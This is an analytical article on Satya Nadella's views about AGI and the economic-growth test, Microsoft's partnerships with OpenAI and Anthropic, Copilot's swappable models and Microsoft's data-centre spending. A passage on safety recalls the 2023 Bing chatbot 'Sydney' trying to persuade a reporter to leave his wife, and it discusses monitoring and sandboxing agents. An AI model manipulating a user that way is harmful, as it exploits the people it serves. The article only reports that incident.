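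An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. That is about 35 years at 2 per cent, 14 at 5 per cent, 10 at 7 per cent and 7 at 10 per cent. In the 35 years that 2 per cent growth takes to double an economy, 10 per cent growth would make it 28 times as large.

By Nadella's test, AGI had not arrived by November 2026. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November, which Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). At that rate it would double in 16 to 17 years. But this is one quarter in one country, and part of the growth came from investment in AI, including data centre construction. Nadella had told Patel that growth "can't just be supply-side" and that the big winners should be the industries that use AI. Productivity is a better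 guide to whether those industries are benefiting, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher than a year before.

Scott had offered Thompson a very different measure of progress in May 2024, when he predicted that a computer would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, before a mathematician did. He expected the computer to need some human help, and said he had bet several people that his prediction would come true. A proof made with AI came in November 2026.

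AI helped to settle one of the hardest problems in mathematics while productivity was growing at an ordinary rate. The main difficulty with Nadella's test is that growth can lag far behind AI's abilities, because companies have to change how they work before a new technology makes them much more productive. Nadella acknowledged this lag in November 2025, when he told Patel that the Industrial Revolution had taken about 70 years to show up as economic growth. He thought AI might take 20 or 25 years. On that schedule, AI could outperform humans at most valuable work in 2030 and still not pass the growth test until the 2050s.

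In Nadella's defence, he wanted to measure AI's benefit rather than its ability. A laboratory can train a model to do well on an exam, but it can't make the world economy grow by 10 per cent that way. Growth is therefore a good check on companies that exaggerate, but a poor way to tell when AI has become powerful enough to be dangerous.

Patel also objected that growth of 10 per cent would add about $10 trillion to the world economy in the first year, and that within a few years the extra output would approach the roughly $60 trillion he estimated people earn in wages. He thought this would require AI to automate or supplement labour on a huge scale, which would be something like AGI after all. Nadella answered that democracies could not remain stable if only capital earned a return, and that people would come to value other kinds of work. His answer gives a reason to want that outcome but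 doesn't explain how the economy would reach it.

### Microsoft's interest in the answer

When Nadella dismissed AGI milestones in February 2025, Microsoft could still have lost much of its access to new models if OpenAI had declared that it had achieved AGI. He proposed a test that OpenAI had no prospect of passing soon. After the October agreement, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* complained more broadly that the two companies had belittled the idea of AGI and then made billions of dollars depend on it.

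Nadella had also been less guarded before there was a contract. In his 2017 book, he wrote that "we're birthing a new species" whose intelligence might have no upper limit. When Patel read him the line, Nadella said that people had to be able to trust AI before anyone claimed it was something as big as a species.

But Nadella held the same view in November 2025, when Microsoft had less to lose because its access to OpenAI's models was secure until 2032. He told Patel that AI was still in its "early innings" and that he saw it as a tool. This suggests that his doubts were sincere, even if they also suited Microsoft.

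One of those doubts, unrelated to growth, came up in the February interview, when Patel asked whether AI would ever automate everything a person can do on a computer. Nadella replied that such work keeps changing. If an AI sorts his email, he can spend his time on the three drafts that most need his attention. An AI may learn to do that too, he said, but then "there will be a third thing".

His point exposes another weakness in the definition that OpenAI and Microsoft used. When machines can do a task cheaply, people usually pay less for it, so the most valuable work may always be the work that still needs humans. AI could keep improving for decades without outperforming humans at most of that work. Patel was not convinced that there would always be work left for humans. He said that cars did not replace horses on every kind of terrain, but nobody employs millions of horses any more. Nadella's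 examples from history don't resolve this objection, because earlier tools took over only some of what people could do.

### Safety, liability and a single winner

Patel also asked about AI that misbehaves without an attacker. In 2023 the new Bing's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, had tried to persuade a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. Patel asked how Microsoft would handle similar faults in AI agents that work on their own for weeks. Nadella said the company set aside computing power for research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. He said Microsoft would also monitor its agents and use them only where it could limit what they did, for example in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software. When Patel pointed out that models were already searching the web, Nadella answered that a company could still control where the code they wrote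 ran.

Nadella expected the law to slow AI down more than engineering would. He argued that nobody can deploy a powerful AI today unless a human accepts liability for it, and that no society will accept "AI did that" as an excuse. He thought a runaway AI might become a real problem, but that legal trouble would come first. This is plausible for a company like Microsoft, which has a lot to lose in court. Patel suggested that some other country might have more permissive laws, and Nadella replied that the world already knows how to deal with rogue states. That gives little protection against harm that spreads before anyone can respond.

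In November 2025 Patel asked Nadella about a harder case, in which a model could learn on the job as people do and companies across the economy used copies of it. The copies could pool what they learned, and the model might become better at every job than its rivals. Nadella agreed that if one model had all the data and never stopped learning, it would be "game set match" and competitors might as well close. He did not expect this to happen. He said programmers already used several models, just as companies use several kinds of database, and he doubted that one model could win in every field, region and type of business at once. The variety of models on the market in 2025 is weak evidence against Patel's scenario, however, because those models could not yet learn in the way he described.

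## Copilot, interchangeable models and data-centre spending

Nadella's doubt that one AI model will win everywhere is also the basis of Microsoft's business plan. An AI product has four layers, from bottom to top: data centres and chips, models, the harness, and applications such as Copilot. The harness is the software that gives a model tools, context and instructions and runs it as an agent that can carry out a task in many steps. Microsoft is strong in data centres and office software but weaker in models. Nadella now argues that customers should be able to swap models freely and that the lasting value is in the layers around them, which is nearly the opposite of what he argued in 2023.

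### From one model to many

On Microsoft's earnings call of 24 October 2023, Nadella said that ChatGPT, Bing Chat and all the Copilots shared one model, which gave the company "very, very high leverage" (Microsoft, 2023). One expensive training run could serve every product, and engineers could tune everything, down to the chips, for the same model. Hood, the chief financial officer, added that Microsoft could quickly move its computing to whichever product had the most demand. Azure already offered other companies' models, but Microsoft built its own products mainly on OpenAI's.

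OpenAI's board dismissed Altman 24 days later. In the May 2024 interview, Nadella said Copilot would use OpenAI's GPT-4o "and mix it up with Phi and others". Phi is a family of models that Microsoft trains partly on text written by larger ones and that are small enough to run on a PC. Nadella said there had historically been "very few winner-take-all" markets. He saw room for a company that built every layer, as Apple did, but believed more in specialists working together, as Microsoft and Intel had. Scott described software that would choose among several models based on cost, quality or privacy.

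By June 2026 Nadella wanted customers to have models of their own. He told Thompson that he had first thought of models as simple services that other software calls, then as something like databases, but that neither comparison was good enough. He now wanted to give every company a "hill-climbing machine", a system that keeps learning to do better at a chosen goal.

To use one, a company first writes private tests that define good work in its business. It builds a practice environment from records of how its tasks get done, has several models attempt them and scores the results. It can choose the cheapest model that passes, or train one further on its own records. Nadella cited a demonstration with Land O'Lakes, an American dairy cooperative, in which a model with 5 billion parameters did a job as well as one with 500 billion. The company keeps what the model learns, so the company's knowledge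 does not become an advantage for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Microsoft's own MAI models are important to this plan. Nadella agreed with Thompson that the deepest customisation was possible only with them, although he said customers could tune an openly available model elsewhere and put it into Copilot. Microsoft had just released seven MAI models, which it said it had built without distillation, the practice of training one model to imitate another. But Nadella told Thompson that Microsoft did use a form of distillation "at the very end", and that some of the performance gains came from OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's alternative to OpenAI therefore still benefits from the company's licence to OpenAI's work, which runs until 2032.

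### Thompson's theory of integration

In *AI Integration and Modularization*, published on Stratechery a week after the 2024 interview, Thompson tested Nadella's preference for specialists. He started from a theory by Clayton Christensen, a business professor who studied how new technologies overturn established companies. Christensen argued that integrated companies win while products are not yet good enough, because engineers who control every part can adjust each one to fit the others. Standard connections between parts rule out some of those adjustments. Christensen expected modular products to win later, once integrated ones did more than customers needed. Thompson had rejected this prediction since 2013, because consumers keep paying extra for integrated products like the iPhone that are pleasant to use.

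In AI, Thompson considered Google the integrated company, with its own chips, models, cloud and applications. Amazon was at the other extreme, mostly selling access to other companies' models. He placed Microsoft in the middle, "but not entirely by choice". Thompson quoted the October 2023 call and argued that OpenAI's crisis a month later had shown Microsoft how risky it was to integrate with a partner it didn't control. He thought Microsoft was now moving towards Amazon's approach as a hedge, but would have preferred more integration.

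Thompson was probably right about what Microsoft wanted. In June 2026 Nadella told him that it made little sense to design AI chips without also building models, because the two need to fit together. The next month Nadella reported that MAI models delivered 40 per cent better performance per watt on Microsoft's Maia 200 chip. Microsoft is therefore integrating its own chips and models while telling customers to keep their models interchangeable.

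It is less clear that the 2023 crisis forced the change. Nadella's language changed within months, but Microsoft (2025) did not announce Anthropic's models for Microsoft 365 Copilot until September 2025. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, described two explanations circulating at the time: Microsoft's tests had found Claude better than GPT for some work, or Microsoft wanted to depend less on OpenAI.

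An account from inside the company supports the first explanation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises reporting by The Information that customers complained in summer 2025 that Copilot was buggy and bad at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president, proposed paying Anthropic for its models. "At the time, that was heresy," he said. If using a second supplier was still heresy a year and a half after Altman's dismissal, the crisis had changed Microsoft's products less than Thompson thought.

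Thompson ended his 2024 article by betting that models would differ too little to avoid becoming commodities. The most valuable companies would then be those whose platforms let developers use any model without thinking about it, much as they use processors. He said he would be wrong if much better models could transform all of computing, because squeezing out every improvement would then matter more and Google's integration would be a greater advantage.

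### How Anthropic changed coding

GitHub Copilot began by completing the line of code a programmer was typing, and Microsoft later added chat. In June 2026 Thompson asked Nadella how Copilot had fallen behind after being first to market. "Anthropic showed up with a model," Nadella said. He agreed that Anthropic had taken a different, more agentic approach, and said the real change was "the agent loop", in which a model keeps working through a task instead of suggesting the next few words.

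This was a significant concession because Microsoft owned GitHub, where much of the world's software is stored, and had OpenAI's models, yet a company that built its own model and harness together changed what customers expected. Christensen's theory predicts that integrated companies will have this advantage when a product isn't yet good enough.

Thompson had bet two years earlier that models would become commodities, but he had already changed his mind. MBI Deep Dives' *Nadella's Flip-Flop*, an investor newsletter from March 2026, quotes his argument that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 became compelling because of changes to Claude Code, the company's harness for programming. He concluded that agents differ mainly in how well model and harness fit together, and that profits would go to the companies that combine them. Companies that had bet on commodity models "may struggle to deliver competitive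 products".

The same newsletter quotes Nadella telling a Morgan Stanley conference that month that customers should keep the harness separate from the model. It points out that Microsoft owns popular harnesses and stores its customers' data but does not own a frontier model outright, so it would earn more if models became interchangeable. Customers also gain from following the advice, because they can more easily leave a supplier that raises its prices or withdraws a model.

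Nadella offered evidence for his view on the July 2026 earnings call (Microsoft, 2026). A small MAI model in Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks at a much lower cost. In security, another small model did 90 per cent of the tasks and passed the rest to a frontier model. Nadella said the combination performed as well as Anthropic's much larger Mythos at half the cost. These results support a narrower claim than his. Routine work can go to whichever model is cheapest, but the hardest tenth still needs a frontier model, and the few companies that make one can charge more for it.

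GitHub Copilot kept growing despite Anthropic's lead. It had 50 million users by July 2026, a figure that does not separate paying users from others, and its revenue rose by more than 60 per cent in one quarter. Copilot now offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Nadella's favourite feature has one model check another's work.

### The Copilot Cowork exchange

Thompson put his new theory to Nadella in June 2026, using the example of Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work that can go through a list of stalled sales and draft the follow-ups. Microsoft had built it with the technology behind Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Thompson suggested that Microsoft had needed Anthropic's whole package, and that the model might not be easy to replace.

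"No, it is," Nadella replied. He said that "the Cowork that I'm using is already mostly defaulted GPT", and that Cowork used the same harness as GitHub Copilot, into which Microsoft could put any model. Thompson accepted that he was misinformed, but pointed out that Microsoft's announcement had credited Anthropic. Nadella said that had been the first version and the product was evolving. Thompson checked afterwards, found no documentation for using other companies' models, and added a note that Microsoft's FAQ still named Anthropic's.

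Microsoft's later announcements show what customers could use:

| Date in 2026 | Models in Copilot Cowork |
|---|---|
| 30 March | Preview version, built with Anthropic's technology |
| 16 June | General release with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6; OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only in the preview programme |
| By 24 August | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models added |
| 11 November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 begins rolling out |

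The June entry comes from Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026). Foley (2026), a journalist who has covered Microsoft for decades, confirmed that Cowork had been "solely Anthropic-based" until then. The August entry comes from Microsoft's release log, *(Co)work in Progress* (ilyagrebnov, 2026), and the November one from Microsoft's *Available today* (2026).

Thompson was therefore right about the product customers had at the time of the interview. Nadella was describing a version that arrived within about ten weeks. The current documentation supports him on the main point, since users can now choose between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models or leave the choice to an automatic mode. He had also promised that every Microsoft product would accept MAI models and customers' own models. But in August the release log still listed Microsoft's model for the product, Cowork 1,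 as coming soon, and it did not mention customers' own models.

The automatic mode also shows why interchangeable models need not be commodities. According to the release log, it sends PowerPoint and graphics work to Anthropic's models and research with citations to OpenAI's. If the models were equally good, the software could choose the cheapest. The terms of use have also differed. When Microsoft first offered Claude in 2025, Anthropic's models ran on Amazon's cloud, and Directions on Microsoft warned that customers who chose them gave up many of the protections they had with OpenAI's models on Azure.

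Microsoft also tried to measure what its harness adds. It ran 12 office tasks, 125 times in all, in both Copilot Cowork and Claude Cowork, using Opus 4.8 in each. Copilot Cowork cost 30 to 40 per cent less per request. This suggests that the harness matters even when the model is the same, but Microsoft's announcement compares only costs, not the quality of the work. Microsoft also calculated its own costs from internal records and Anthropic's from public prices.

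### Copilot's customers and the AI PC

Microsoft 365 Copilot had 30 million paid seats in July 2026, up from 20 million a quarter earlier. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reported that Microsoft gave no new total in October. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that Nadella instead said daily users had risen by almost 50 per cent in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Employers usually buy the seats, so daily use is a better sign of whether employees find Copilot useful, but Microsoft did not give the number of daily users. NHS England, one of the largest customers, is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial in which, according to Nadella, it saved staff an average of 43 minutes a day.

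Microsoft is also changing how it charges for Copilot. Nadella told Thompson that Microsoft had not raised the price of its office software for more than a decade, because better hardware and software kept lowering its costs. Agents changed this, since a thousand of them working around the clock use a lot of computing power. Cowork customers now pay for a Copilot licence and for each task, in credits that cost one cent each. GitHub Copilot began charging for usage in June 2026, and Hood said its growing use had been hurting profit margins until then. Usage charges strengthen the case for interchangeable models, because customers also save money when a cheaper model does the job.

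Running models on the customer's own machine also saves on cloud computing. Nadella made this case in May 2024 for the Copilot+ PC, whose AI chip can run small models such as Phi without an internet connection. Thompson remarked that this computing was practically free for Microsoft because the customer paid for the electricity. Nadella was most enthusiastic about Recall, which lets people find something they have seen on their PC by describing it, and called it "a pretty killer feature". Microsoft postponed Recall a month later after security researchers criticised it, and released it in April 2025 as a feature that users have to turn on.

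The new PCs have not produced lasting growth for Windows. Revenue from Windows licences to PC makers and from Microsoft's own devices fell by 22 per cent in July to September 2026, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. The fall is weak evidence about the AI features, because parts had become more expensive and many customers had already replaced their PCs when support for Windows 10 ended in 2025. In June 2026 Nadella was still promoting the idea, now as "unmetered intelligence" for companies worried about their cloud bills, but Thompson told him it felt like a side project.

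### Capital spending

Most of Microsoft's AI computing still takes place in data centres. In May 2024 Thompson pointed out that over seven years capital expenditure had risen from 13 to 26 per cent of gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of providing the products. He asked Nadella why he was confident that the spending would pay off.

Nadella said that a hyperscaler had to spend $50 billion or $60 billion a year just to be in the market, and that capex could not "far outstrip" revenue growth. He said spending on training comes in steps, because a company has to commit a large block of chips to a new model before it knows what the model will earn. Inference spending, he said, follows demand, so a company can add capacity as usage grows and slow down if it falls. He said a downturn did not scare him, because adjusting to one was "not that hard".

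Capex has since grown much faster than revenue. In April to June 2026 it was $41 billion, or 68 per cent of gross profit, which was about $60 billion on revenue of $90 billion (a 67 per cent margin). Counting only the cash Microsoft paid for property and equipment, which leaves out finance leases, the figure was 59 per cent. A single quarter is not a perfect comparison with Thompson's figures, but the ratio of capex to gross profit has more than doubled in two years, while revenue grew by 18 per cent in the latest financial year.

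Spending rose again in the July to September quarter, to $45.2 billion, and Hood expected more than $50 billion in the last three months of the year. Microsoft would then be spending in one quarter roughly what Nadella had said a company must spend in a year to be in the market. Hood put the total for 2026 at about $170 billion. An accounting change makes this figure look smaller, because Microsoft now assumes that its data centres will last 25 years instead of 15, so fewer of its future leases will count as capex.

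Demand has also grown, as Nadella predicted. Azure's revenue in July to September was 48 per cent higher than a year before, and Hood said customers still wanted more computing than Microsoft could supply. When an analyst asked in July what would happen if the industry built too much, Hood answered that about two thirds of capital spending went on chips and other equipment with short lives, which Microsoft can order late and stop ordering if demand weakens. Nadella added that everyone was reading about 1873, the year a financial panic ended a boom in railway building. Hood's answer does not apply to the chips already in Microsoft's data centres, which would lose value quickly if they stood idle.

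### Dividing scarce computing

In June 2026 Thompson asked Nadella whether Microsoft had underinvested in data centres. The company had reportedly paused some data centre projects in early 2025, and it was spending a smaller share of its cash flow on capital expenditure than its rivals were. Nadella replied, "Not really," and explained that he divided computing capacity among three uses: Azure's customers, Microsoft's own applications, and research, including the MAI models.

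Thompson pressed Nadella on what happens when Microsoft doesn't have enough computing capacity for Azure customers, its own applications and its research. In January 2026 Azure's growth had fallen just short of expectations after Microsoft gave more computing to its applications and research. Thompson said an Azure customer might conclude, "I'm competing against my supplier". Nadella replied that he did not want to disappoint the large companies that had trusted Microsoft longest. He was turning away new AI laboratories that wanted to rent chips, business he called "easy money".

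Nadella had given a reason for this in October 2025, when he said Microsoft did not want a business in which customers bought only one thing, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. A typical large company also pays for storage, databases and office software, and is less likely to leave than a start-up that only needs chips for its next training run. Research can also pay off if MAI models make Copilot cheaper to run.

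These are good reasons for dividing the computing as he did, but Thompson had asked about the total. A company that turns away paying customers for lack of capacity has built too little for current demand, even if its caution later proves wise. Money was not the only limit, however, since Hood said in October 2026 that capex was lower than expected partly because other companies had delivered capacity late.

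Nadella was still arguing for a broad customer base that month, when he told analysts that selling capacity to "like four customers" was not a business. Two days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing by May 2033. That is about $7 billion a year, or roughly 7 per cent of Azure's revenue in the latest financial year, so it does not contradict his argument. But Microsoft also holds shares in Anthropic, uses its models in Copilot and competes with it for programmers and office workers. Its relationship with Anthropic is now about as complicated as its relationship with OpenAI, though it depends on Anthropic far less.
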